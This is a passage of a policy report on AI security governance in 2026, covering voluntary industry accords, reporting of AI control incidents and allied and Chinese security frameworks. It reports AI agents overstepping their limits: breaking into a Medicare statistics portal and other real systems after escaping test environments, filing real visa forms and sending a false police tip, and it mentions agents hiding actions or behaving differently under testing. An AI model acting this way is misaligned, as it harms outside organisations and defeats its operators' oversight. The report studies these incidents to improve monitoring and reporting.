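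In *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability*, BBB National Programs, an American non-profit that runs self-regulation schemes for other industries, accepts that voluntary review can help governments and companies understand the risks of AI. But it argues that managing those risks takes independent parties who can assess whether companies keep their commitments. The accord has independent assessors but gives the public no way to learn what they found.

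### How well companies kept earlier promises

Frontier developers had made similar commitments twice before. In July 2023 President Biden's White House obtained promises from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more, including Nvidia, signed that September, according to Akin Gump's *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies* (2023), and Apple signed in 2024. In May 2024, 16 companies from several countries signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, and four more joined later.

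| | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | White House, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 16 in the end | 20 in the end | 6 |
| Main promises on security | Test models before release; protect model weights; guard against insiders; share information about vulnerabilities | Publish a safety policy that defines unacceptable risks; do not build or release a model if its risks cannot be kept below that limit | Monitor models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking; check that the controls work |
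| Checks by outsiders | Some external testing | Publication of the policy by February 2025 | An external auditor or evaluator |

None of the three agreements has a penalty for breaking it. In 2023 the Associated Press reporters O'Brien and Miller noted that some of the commitments called for outside oversight without specifying who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account. The 2026 accord is clearer about the auditor's place in the company but not about who the auditor should be. The 2023 commitments were also a stopgap. AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) records that Biden's officials announced at the same time that they were preparing an executive order and would seek bipartisan legislation. The signatories of the 2026 accord accept that turning their promises into law may eventually make sense, but Trump opposes new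 federal legislation.

The best evidence on compliance comes from *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* by Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025). They scored all 16 companies on the 2023 commitments, using only what each had made public. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, but the average was 53%. Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, with an average of 17% and 11 companies at zero.

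The 11 companies that scored zero may still protect their weights, because a company with excellent security that never mentions it would get the same score as one with no security. Some of the 16 companies also mainly use or adapt other companies' models, so they have fewer valuable weights to protect. Even so, a public promise is of limited use if the public cannot find out whether the company kept it.

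The Seoul commitments are easier to check because they had a deadline and required a document. By March 2025, a month after the deadline, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, had counted 12 companies with a published policy. The other eight of the 20 had none, including Zhipu, the Chinese company now called Z.ai. All six companies that signed the 2026 accord had published theirs, so they have a record of meeting a commitment that was specific, public and fairly easy to keep.

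Companies have found it harder to keep promises that could slow their AI development. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published a detailed account of its safety tests. TIME reported that sixty British politicians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments, and that Google said it was honouring them. In February 2026 TIME reported that Anthropic had dropped a central promise from its safety policy, never to train a model unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. Anthropic argued that stopping alone while rivals went ahead could make the world less safe. That may be right, and it is a good reason for a law that binds the rivals too.

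### Do companies write their own rules?

Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, traced the idea for the accord to a conversation between Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, at a state dinner the week before. Zuckerberg circulated a draft, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang gathered support. Politico's sources called Zuckerberg the chief architect, though some said that administration officials had helped shape the text.

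A company can write a sensible rule, and the four layers resemble the way banks check their own risks. But such a draft is likely to leave out a date, a duty to publish and a consequence, all of which would burden the signatories. The industry also has unusual access to this White House. CSIS describes the "astonishing sway" of technology executives, who can hold up a presidential directive or let it through. Brockman and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with the president, according to The Straits Times. None of this shows that the donation led to a softer accord, but it gives the public a reason to want outside checks. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that September, 73% of Americans worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm.

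Small companies have a different complaint. The political economist Victor Menaldo told Michigan Public (2023) that established firms could "game" such agreements to their own benefit while "the newcomers don't have a say". A committee of independent directors and an annual audit cost Google almost nothing, but could be a serious expense for a laboratory of 30 people if customers or regulators began to expect them. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported a similar complaint from smaller developers about the unpublished August framework for testing models, which the companies at a White House meeting accepted.

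Early access to strong models raises a similar worry. Glasswing's first partners included CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security products and could use Mythos to improve them before smaller competitors got it. Anthropic had a good reason to start with large companies, because a repair to Windows or Linux protects far more people than a repair to a small firm's accounting software. The partners' customers also benefit. A dentist who uses Firefox, for example, received Mozilla's 271 fixes in an ordinary update. But nobody used Mythos to scan the specialised program that runs the dentist's X-ray machine, so the program's maker will be behind in fixing its flaws when attackers get a similar model. Anthropic and the government could reduce this disadvantage by reserving some access for small suppliers of important software.

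Defenders of voluntary work point to its speed. Zuckerberg's idea became a signed accord in about a week, while Europe's standard for high-risk systems is more than a year late. But signing quickly only helps if the companies also act quickly, and an accord without dates doesn't ensure that. Glasswing is a better example of speed, because Anthropic had partners scanning their software in April, two months before Trump signed an order telling the Treasury to coordinate such work.

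Companies also know things that the state does not, because they see a new model first and employ the engineers who built it. Government testers have still managed to get into such complex models, although Trump told reporters that this was "very hard" for outsiders. British specialists, for example, wrote new hijacking attacks that fooled an agent far more often than the known ones did. The companies' knowledge is therefore a strong reason to include them, but it does little to justify leaving the checking to them.

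Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that only regulation, strong legal liability and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. People can already bring liability claims without a new law from Congress. Duball reports that OpenAI faces a class action in California over the Hugging Face breach, based partly on a state computer-crime law. Anthropic warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" in the prospectus for its share sale. A court can award damages only after someone has suffered harm, but it can make a company hand over its records, which the accord cannot do.

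## Reporting and responding to AI incidents

A court or regulator can act on an AI incident only after someone outside the company learns of it. In 2026 this often took months, partly because developers had not noticed what their own agents had done.

### The Medicare portal

Early on 19 June 2026, an AI agent that OpenAI was running internally broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent's task was to research medical spending. It tried and failed to get unpublished data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then retrieved public and non-public files from the Medicare site. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) calls this the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

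The direct harm was small. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, said the files held aggregated statistics and no individual's medical data. Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026) reports that he also said nothing had compromised the system "in any way". That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's own account, in which the agent read parts of the site's internal files and settings and created a small test file on the server.

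The delay caused more anger than the damage. In November the government released almost 100 pages of e-mails and text messages, from which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructed most of this timeline:

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach, after reviewing "billions" of past agent runs | 54 |
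| 10 September | OpenAI e-mailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff saw the e-mail | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirmed the flaw | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cyber officials heard about it | 92 |
| 23 September | The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, told the public | 96 |

OpenAI sent the e-mail to an address for security tips from the public, where it sat for almost 36 hours, but OpenAI was responsible for most of the delay. The messages also show that government staff worried OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready to do so.

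OpenAI apologised on 28 September and acknowledged that it should have notified the government sooner (Smalley and Greig, *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*, 2026). It promised money for Australian cyber defences and a local response team. It also offered to help work out how developers and governments should disclose such incidents (OpenAI, *How we will do better for Australia*, 2026). An Australian taskforce is examining whether the breach was illegal.

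### What Anthropic found in its records

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic responded by searching its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, which it published on 30 July, describes three cases in which a Claude model gained access to another organisation's real systems.

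The search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed some. In August, while collecting transcripts to share with the evaluation group METR, Anthropic noticed a set it had overlooked and found a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then scanned about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first pass flagged, and the scan found nothing else as serious. All four break-ins happened in tests built by the same outside partner. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the tests were misconfigured.

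A month later, on 9 October, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which describes models that submitted sensitive forms on real websites or worked around restrictions on data. Some of the sites belonged to federal, state and local government agencies in the United States. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. It considers these cases much less severe than the break-ins.

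*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes two AI incidents. In the first, a model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form could not load it, so it found the real form on a State Department website. Between May and August it filed 20 incomplete visa applications, none of which the department processed. In the second, another model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October, and the police criticised the delay.

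A false tip sent through a public form is probably harder to find in millions of transcripts than a break-in, because filling in a form is ordinary behaviour. Nobody knows how many cases remain. In *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, Johnson (2026) reports that Google and Meta also had escapes and that many researchers at frontier companies think there may have been hundreds or even thousands over the summer.

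### What counts as a control incident

The American agencies NIST, NSA and CISA agreed on terms for these events on 16 October, in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). In a control incident, one or more AI agents take significant actions that nobody instructed and that breach limits their operator set to define the task or to keep humans in charge. These limits can be implicit, so the Medicare breach counts even if OpenAI never told its agent not to hack the Australian government.

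A near-miss is an event that stopped short of a control incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. An agent that looks for a way out of its test environment and doesn't find one would usually qualify.

The AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas a computer system or its data is the target of an ordinary cybersecurity incident. One event can be both, as the Medicare breach was, but an agent that makes an unauthorised payment or moves a robot arm when it shouldn't may cause a control incident without hacking anything. If an attacker uses prompt injection to make an agent leak files, the agencies treat the action as instructed by the attacker, so the leak is a cybersecurity incident and not primarily a control incident.

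The distinction also affects who can report an incident. The victim of an ordinary hack can at least see the damage to its own systems, but Services Australia seems to have learned of the breach only from OpenAI's e-mail. Even a victim that notices an intruder may be unable to tell that it was somebody's test agent, and often only the developer has the records that explain what happened.

The definition is hard to apply in some cases. In Anthropic's four break-ins, the tests required hacking, and the models had been told that their environment was simulated. They attacked real organisations largely because of a human mistake. The definition probably covers these break-ins, since the operator meant to confine the attacks to the simulation, but it puts a badly configured test in the same category as an agent that knowingly ignores an order. It also depends on what counts as "significant", and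 the agencies have left a common severity score for future work. The NSA (2026) press release confuses matters slightly by describing control incidents as having "real-world impacts", whereas under the document itself an incident counts even if it affects no one outside the company.

NIST had begun work on managing AI incidents before most of these cases became public. More than 400 people attended a workshop on 14 May. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists next steps, including an update to NIST's main guide on responding to cyber incidents and clearer responsibilities for developers, deployers and users.

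### The ten practices, applied to the Medicare breach

The practices are voluntary. The agencies wrote them mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, and grouped them into five stages.

To prepare for incidents, a company should set up technical controls (practice 1) and train its staff to respond (practice 2). The controls include giving each agent only the access it needs, routing its internet traffic through a monitored gateway, and limiting it to approved sites where possible. A list of approved sites might not have protected the Medicare portal, because a government statistics site is an obvious place to research medical spending and could easily have been on the list. A gateway that allowed ordinary page requests and blocked unusual ones would have had a better chance of protecting it, and an instruction to stop when a site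 refuses access might have too. For staff, the agencies recommend drills, a severity score for incidents, and a channel through which outsiders can report them. With a severity score, OpenAI's security team might have recognised in August that a break-in at a foreign government's health agency could not wait another month.

Detection would probably have made the biggest difference. Practice 3 is to monitor for unexpected activity, and this agent had already tried to get non-public data from the Institute of Health and Welfare. An alert at that point might have left OpenAI with a near-miss to investigate instead of a breach. It was late morning at OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters, so staff were presumably available to read the alert.

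Practice 4 is to check that the monitors work and that nobody can tamper with them. A company could, for instance, plant a fake break-in among its transcripts and see whether the monitor finds it. Johnson reports that METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that companies rely almost entirely on AI systems to watch their agents because there is too much data for people to read. But Anthropic's first search also relied on an AI agent, and it missed a whole set of transcripts.

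When responding to an incident, a company should preserve and analyse evidence (practice 5) and shut down the unwanted activity (practice 6). OpenAI did reasonably well on evidence, since it could still reconstruct in August what the agent had done in June. It could not shut the activity down because nobody knew it was happening. The agencies suggest writing responses to particular situations in advance and automating them, which would at least let software halt an agent within seconds.

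The seventh practice, the only one for recovery, is for the company to verify and strengthen the controls meant to contain its agents before they resume work. Johnson notes that senior executives should take part in the decision to restart, after hearing about the risks. By August the Medicare run was long over, so for OpenAI the practice would have meant checking other agents with the same kind of access. Anthropic took a similar step in October, when it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

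The last three practices are to coordinate with the people affected (8), notify the government (9) and share information publicly (10). OpenAI sent an e-mail at least 29 days after making its internal record, and sent it to an inbox meant for tips from strangers. A telephone call to Australia's national cyber officials would have saved more than a week. The practices can't fix delays at the agency receiving the report, which will lose time if it checks its security inbox only once a day, however promptly a developer writes.

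### Who has to report, and how fast

The federal practices are voluntary. The president's Super Intelligence Force used stricter language in early October. It said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and its leaders' warning to companies also named "delayed notification" and "inadequate corrective action", as Stan reported. The reporting system that Emil Michael is designing would give officials early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. It would cover more than control incidents, since a jailbreak needs a human attacker. No statute requires anyone to use the system.

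Two American states have laws requiring AI incidents to be reported. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and largely follows California's definition of a reportable incident. In the EU, Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and the code of practice that many of them signed sets deadlines for doing so.

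| Scheme | What triggers a report | Who receives it | Deadline | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US key practices | Control incidents; sharing of near-misses encouraged | Those affected; NIST, the NSA and CISA | None that binds | None |
| Super Intelligence Force | Breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems | Federal officials, through a system still being designed | "Immediately", with no legal force | None of its own |
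| California, SB 53 | Death or injury from stolen weights or loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model that deceives its developer in a way that raises such a risk | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours to a suitable authority if lives are in imminent danger | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers |
| New York, RAISE Act | Largely the same as California | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
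| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law | The Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Zhang and Kodama (2025), in *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, see the EU's code and American state laws converging on written safety policies. Incident-reporting deadlines still differ considerably, though, and the thresholds for reporting are high everywhere. The Medicare breach killed or injured nobody and, on the public facts, was not a catastrophe, so California's law would not have required a report even if the agent had broken into a portal in California. The same is true of the visa applications and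 the false police tip.

European law comes closer, since the code sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, which could include a break-in like the one at Hugging Face. The Commission's inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic may clarify whether the duty to report extends to models still in testing.

Another weakness of all the fixed deadlines is that they start when the developer learns of the incident. If a 72-hour rule had covered the Medicare breach, OpenAI would have had to report it by 15 August at the latest, cutting the 83-day delay by at least 26 days. But the time before OpenAI noticed the breach, up to 54 days, would not have broken the rule. A company that monitors its agents carelessly has longer to report than one that watches them closely, so a reporting deadline needs to come with a duty to monitor.

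A separate federal law, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA), will require operators of critical infrastructure to tell CISA about substantial attacks against them within 72 hours and about ransom payments within 24 hours. More than four years later, the duty is still not in force because CISA must first issue a detailed rule. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reported on 10 November that the rule was awaiting White House review. CISA has meanwhile added more detail about attackers' methods to its voluntary reporting form.

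### Candour or publicity?

Healey (2026), in *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?*, wants policymakers to tie reporting to its public purposes. For AI incidents, these purposes require different information at different times. A victim needs a warning within hours, even if the details are wrong. Engineers at other companies need an accurate explanation, which may take weeks. The public needs to know whether a company is careless, which the company would be most reluctant to put in writing.

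As Hoefer points out, a useful incident report records what failed, what the engineers knew and when they knew it, and a plaintiff or prosecutor would also want that record. OpenAI already faces a class action over Hugging Face. If every honest report can become evidence, lawyers will write the reports, and other developers will learn little from them.

Aviation faced this problem in the 1970s. On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain on its approach to Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United crew had misunderstood the approach in the same way and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's. After the crash, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a scheme for reporting close calls. Pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could take away their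 licences, so NASA, which has no power over pilots, began running the scheme in 1976.

The scheme still works much as it did then. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty from the FAA. NASA removes names from the reports, which include close calls, and publishes many of them. The scheme excludes crimes and accidents. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents separately and publishes its findings.

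Something similar could work for AI. The agent's failed attempt on the Institute of Health and Welfare could have gone into a confidential database, and the Medicare breach into a public report once Services Australia had fixed the flaw. Hoefer cites research by the think tank GovAI that also recommends covering near-misses and encouraging early, candid reports.

The comparison has limits. NASA can keep a pilot anonymous among hundreds of thousands of others, but only a handful of companies build frontier models, so a report about an agent with a particular design might identify its maker even without a name. Pilots also have a personal reason to want safer flying. At an AI company, engineers may want to report a close call when executives do not, for example during a share sale.

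Under CIRCIA, a cybersecurity law, regulators may not base enforcement on information they obtained only from a company's report, though they can still use evidence they find elsewhere. Nobody can sue a company merely for having reported. Similar rules seem fair for AI developers, because they would protect companies that report incidents without excusing the incidents themselves.

The NSA has the expertise to understand an agent's attack, and it can keep these reports secret. Some secrecy is necessary because a report may describe a flaw that nobody has fixed. But, as with the vulnerability clearinghouse, the NSA might want to use the flaw itself. Michael is an awkward recipient because he wrote the memo that the Pentagon relied on when it labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and his department buys models from Anthropic's competitors. Anthropic might reasonably hesitate to tell him everything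 that went wrong in its laboratory.

Among American agencies, NIST is the closest equivalent of NASA, since it neither punishes companies nor gathers intelligence. But under the October practices, companies would share information with NIST, the NSA and CISA, so NIST could not promise to keep a report from the other two.

Developers are not the only ones who benefit from secrecy. Anthropic withheld the names of the organisations in its October report partly because those organisations asked it to. Australian officials wanted to control the timing of the Medicare announcement. California exempts incident reports from its public records law. It will publish an anonymised summary each year from 2027, but the reporting threshold is so high that the first summary may contain almost nothing. Much of what the public knows about the summer's incidents comes from companies that chose to publish and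 from an Australian senator, Fatima Payman, who asked for the e-mails.

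## Joint guidance among allies and the frameworks of other states

Security agencies in allied countries write some of their advice together because AI security risks cross borders. An AI agent run by an American company broke into an Australian government website, for example, and organisations in every country build on the same few models. Each government still sets its own binding rules. China has built its own system, in which AI security includes control over what a model may write.

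### How allies write guidance together

One agency usually leads the work, and agencies in other countries help with the text or endorse it. Officials call an endorsement "co-sealing" because each agency puts its seal on the document. In April 2026, for example, the NSA joined the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), Australia's signals intelligence agency, in releasing guidance on AI agents (NSA, 2026). Companies also contribute, and ASIS International's *U.S., UK Release Guidelines to Ensure Security Is Baked into Artificial Intelligence* lists Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and Palantir among those that helped with the first joint text in 2023.

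Joint guidance is not binding. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) carries a disclaimer that all actions taken under it are voluntary, so a power company can ignore it without breaking any rule. Joint guidance is still useful because a Canadian hospital and its American supplier can work from the same list. But every agency that signs has to accept the wording, which probably helps explain why the texts contain so few numbers or deadlines.

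### From building models to using agents

Four of the joint texts show how the advice has changed:

| Published | Subject | Who signed |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Developing AI systems securely | 23 agencies from 18 countries, led by Britain with the United States |
| May 2025 | Protecting the data that AI systems learn from and use | The NSA, CISA and the FBI, with agencies from Australia, New Zealand and Britain |
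| December 2025 | AI in industrial systems | Nine agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Britain |
| April 2026 | AI agents | ASD, CISA and the NSA, with agencies from Canada, New Zealand and Britain |

The 2023 guidelines had the widest support. UK NCSC's *UK and US develop new global guidelines for AI security* lists signatories from every G7 country and from Chile, Israel, Nigeria, Singapore and South Korea. The guidelines are mainly for providers of AI systems and cover design, development, deployment, and operation and maintenance. CISA (2023) presented them as a complement to the voluntary commitments American AI companies had made that summer.

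By 2025 the agencies were writing for organisations that use AI. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025) is aimed at defence suppliers, government agencies and operators of critical infrastructure. It recommends recording where data came from, signing each change to it, and keeping the history in a ledger that nobody can alter unnoticed. It also suggests that buyers ask for a formal certificate that a model's training data contains no known compromised material. A developer that has never looked for poisoned data could truthfully sign such a certificate, because it covers only known material.

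The December 2025 guidance from CISA and its partners covers AI in systems that control physical equipment. For example, a water company that wants a model to predict pump failures would send out the readings the model needs without giving it a permanent way back into the plant's network. An engineer would decide whether to act on each prediction, and the company would set a point at which it stops using the model and returns to its old methods. Staff should also keep practising manual operation, because people who rely on a model can lose the skill to work without it. The agencies warn that existing AI standards mostly fit office computers rather than industrial ones.

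The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) is more cautious than any of these. It advises organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and never to give them broad access. It also suggests asking whether a repetitive task is necessary before handing it to an agent.

One of its examples is a purchasing agent with access to an organisation's finances, e-mail and contracts. Other agents come to trust it. An attacker takes over a minor tool the agent uses and, through it, changes contracts and approves payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent did everything. To prevent this, the agencies recommend giving every agent its own cryptographic identity, refusing any agent that isn't on a register, and checking permissions at each action instead of once at the start. They also recommend that a person approve high-stakes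 actions and that agents be unable to edit the logs.

The agencies also treat the agent itself as a possible risk. They warn that an agent told to keep a server running might turn off security updates to avoid restarts, and that some AI systems have hidden their actions or behaved differently during testing.

The advice to limit use to low-risk tasks is safe, but many organisations will not follow it. Five weeks after the NSA signed the guidance, President Trump told American national security agencies in his memorandum to give their staff the most advanced models without delay. Agencies can follow both, since an analyst can use a powerful model without letting it act alone, but the memorandum makes cautious adoption harder to defend inside an agency.

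The number of countries behind the joint guidance fell from 18 in 2023 to five in 2026. The five belong to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, whose members are used to sharing secrets, and a small group can probably agree on a text faster. In June 2026 their cyber chiefs issued a short call to action, which asks leaders to assess their risks, get the basics right, give security staff authority and money, and stay involved. NCSC NZ's *Leaders of Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Call to Action* adds that New Zealand's agency was using frontier models. The agency published this on 23 June, while American export controls still kept foreigners from using Anthropic's two newest models. It did not name the models it was using, but an ally that relies on American models for its defence has reason to worry about such controls.

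The latest warnings support the emphasis on basics. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) reports numerous incidents in which attackers used tools such as HexStrike and PentAGI to let AI agents carry out stages of attacks on federal and local government and critical infrastructure. These tools make attacks faster and more numerous, but the attacks use the same methods and target the same flaws as before. The British agency published its own advice, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, at about the same time.

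### The network of AI institutes

Testing bodies have a network separate from the cyber agencies. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. China and India are not members.

At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the network's members dropped "safety" from its name, as Britain and the United States had already done with their national institutes. It is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain coordinates it, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

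The members run joint tests to find out whether they can measure the same thing in the same way. Britain, Japan and Singapore led one exercise, described in the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), on how well models follow safety rules in different languages. A developer that tests its safeguards mostly in English may not notice that they fail in Swahili. According to the department's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), the same three countries led a later exercise that tested agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity.

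AISI reports that the network's members met in Seoul in July 2026, alongside companies and civil society groups. That month the network, which abbreviates its name to NAAIMES, also issued its first best-practice document. In it, the network argues that businesses and governments will need good outside evaluators before they can trust AI (NAAIMES, 2026). The document could help fill a gap in the White House accord of September, whose signatories promised to hire external auditors but did not agree on what the auditors should test. However, the network licenses no evaluators and cannot make a developer hand over a model.

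### American standards abroad

The Trump administration wants other countries to adopt American approaches to AI security. In 2025, the Commerce Department renamed its AI testing institute CAISI and told it to guard against "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology and help ensure American dominance of international AI standards. Executive Order 14320, signed that July, supports the export of complete packages of American AI. Each package must include measures to secure the models, along with chips, data systems and software, so a country that buys one would also get American security practices.

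The network of institutes is another route. CAISI hosted the San Diego meeting, and NIST (2026) noted that the preliminary consensus there reflected many of CAISI's projects, including its draft on automated testing. NIST also promised that CAISI would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network. Other members may still adopt good American methods, but they have reason to check whether a proposed test favours American models.

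American texts already have influence through the joint guidance. The 2025 advice on data refers readers to NIST's catalogue of security controls, and the 2026 advice on agents refers them to NIST's work on network design. The United States has had fewer AI-specific controls to share because NIST has not finished its overlays. CISA and its partners directed industrial operators to the European specification that grew out of the British code. Ireland's cyber agency, NCSC-IE, did the same for its public sector. Its paper *Securing AI Adoption in the Public Sector* reduces the European standard to seven principles, each with questions that a small public body can work through. A government that has trained its staff on one text has little reason to switch to a later American one that covers the same material.

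### China's wider idea of security

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so officials in Beijing did not need a new term when they moved from one to the other. Their documents put stolen data, unreliable models, political content and loss of human control under the same heading.

The broadest of them is the *AI Safety Governance Framework*, whose second version appeared in September 2025. The national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published the first version a year earlier. The framework separates risks in the technology, such as poisoned data, from risks in how people use it and from wider effects on society. It grades risk by where a system is used, how capable it is and how many people it reaches. It also covers dangers that concern Western laboratories, including help with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and systems that escape human control.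 Although it is guidance rather than law, it shows which subjects regulators and standards writers are likely to take up.

China's amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, is binding. Its new article on AI commits the state to supporting research, training data and computing power, and to improving ethical rules, risk monitoring and security supervision. The article gives AI companies almost no specific duties, but the amendments raise the penalties for ordinary security failures to as much as 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) in the worst cases. Another new article places cybersecurity work under the leadership of the Communist Party.

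The detailed duties come from rules on generative AI that the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), issued with six other bodies in 2023. Providers must uphold "core socialist values". Their models must not produce content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, harms the country's image or undermines national unity and social stability. If a model does, the provider must stop the output, correct the model by retraining or other means, and report the matter. A service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people needs a security assessment and an entry in the CAC's register.

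TC260 turned these duties into numbers in February 2024, in *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*. A company that wants to launch a chatbot in Shanghai has to do roughly the following:

1. Check the training data. Reviewers read at least 4,000 randomly chosen items and must find at least 96% of them acceptable. The company may not use a source if more than 5% of its content is illegal or harmful.
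2. Write at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, put at least 1,000 of them to the model, and get acceptable answers to at least 90%.
3. Show that the model refuses at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse.
4. Show that it refuses no more than 5% of the questions it ought to answer, which include questions about China's political system, history and heroes.
5. Submit the results to the local office of the CAC, which can test the model itself before the service goes on the national register.

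The fourth step prevents a company from complying simply by making its model refuse anything political. By the end of 2024 the CAC had registered 302 services. A national standard based on the 2024 text took effect in November 2025. It is formally a recommendation, but a company that needs to register has good reason to follow it.

These requirements include pass marks, so an assessor would find them easier to apply than the European standard, which calls for tests but has no pass mark. However, the pass marks mostly apply to content. Eight of the 31 risks concern socialist values, and others cover discrimination, business misconduct and harm to individuals. Under the 2024 text, developers should also pay attention to malware and biological weapons, but neither is among the 31 risks. This may be one reason why Moonshot's Kimi K3, a model from a country with compulsory registration, never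 refused to attempt an exploit in the American and British tests.

The 2023 rules also apply only to services offered to the public in China, so they do not cover a model that a laboratory uses internally or one that a foreigner downloads and runs abroad. China's system therefore does little about stolen weights or an agent that escapes during a test.

On 3 November 2026 China's economic planning agency announced that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, as the broadcaster ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a "safety valve"*. These standards could cover training and internal testing, which registration mostly does not, but it is unclear from the announcement whether they will be compulsory.

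China and the United States still cooperate little on AI. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes the two countries as moving apart, though AI was on the agenda when Xi Jinping visited the White House in September. *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) treats that visit as the start of a dialogue.

### Australia puts the basics first

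In the spring of 2026, governments and companies competed for early access to Claude Mythos. Australia's Department of Home Affairs, however, told government bodies that they could defend themselves without the newest and most powerful models, in a policy advisory quoted in iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*.

The Protective Security Policy Framework's *Cyber Security Readiness in the Frontier AI Era* (2026) warns of a "vulnerability storm", in which AI makes known flaws and old systems more dangerous. Its remedy is the Essential Eight, a list of measures such as installing patches, limiting administrators' powers and keeping backups. Agencies must follow this advisory, and the national audit office had already faulted some of them on these measures. They are to turn to AI after they have dealt with their old systems and reduced the number of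 ways attackers can get in.

A month later, Australia's Information Security Manual seemed to point the other way. In IDM's *From Securing AI to using AI for Cyber Defence*, the consultant Ghaith Kayed goes through the new controls in the June edition:

- suitable AI models "are used" to help detect attacks (ISM-2117), look for weaknesses (ISM-2119) and test software (ISM-2122)
- developers without enough security knowledge for a task are not used (ISM-2121), and "developers" now includes AI
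- when a user deletes a chat, the application securely deletes its prompts and outputs too (ISM-2123)

The two texts are compatible if a "suitable" model can be an ordinary one. An agency could use a modest model to sort its alerts without waiting for access to Mythos. But Kayed points out that the manual does not define "suitable" or explain how to judge whether a coding agent knows enough about security. Organisations also choose and adapt the manual's controls to suit their own risks, so "are used" is less strict than it appears.

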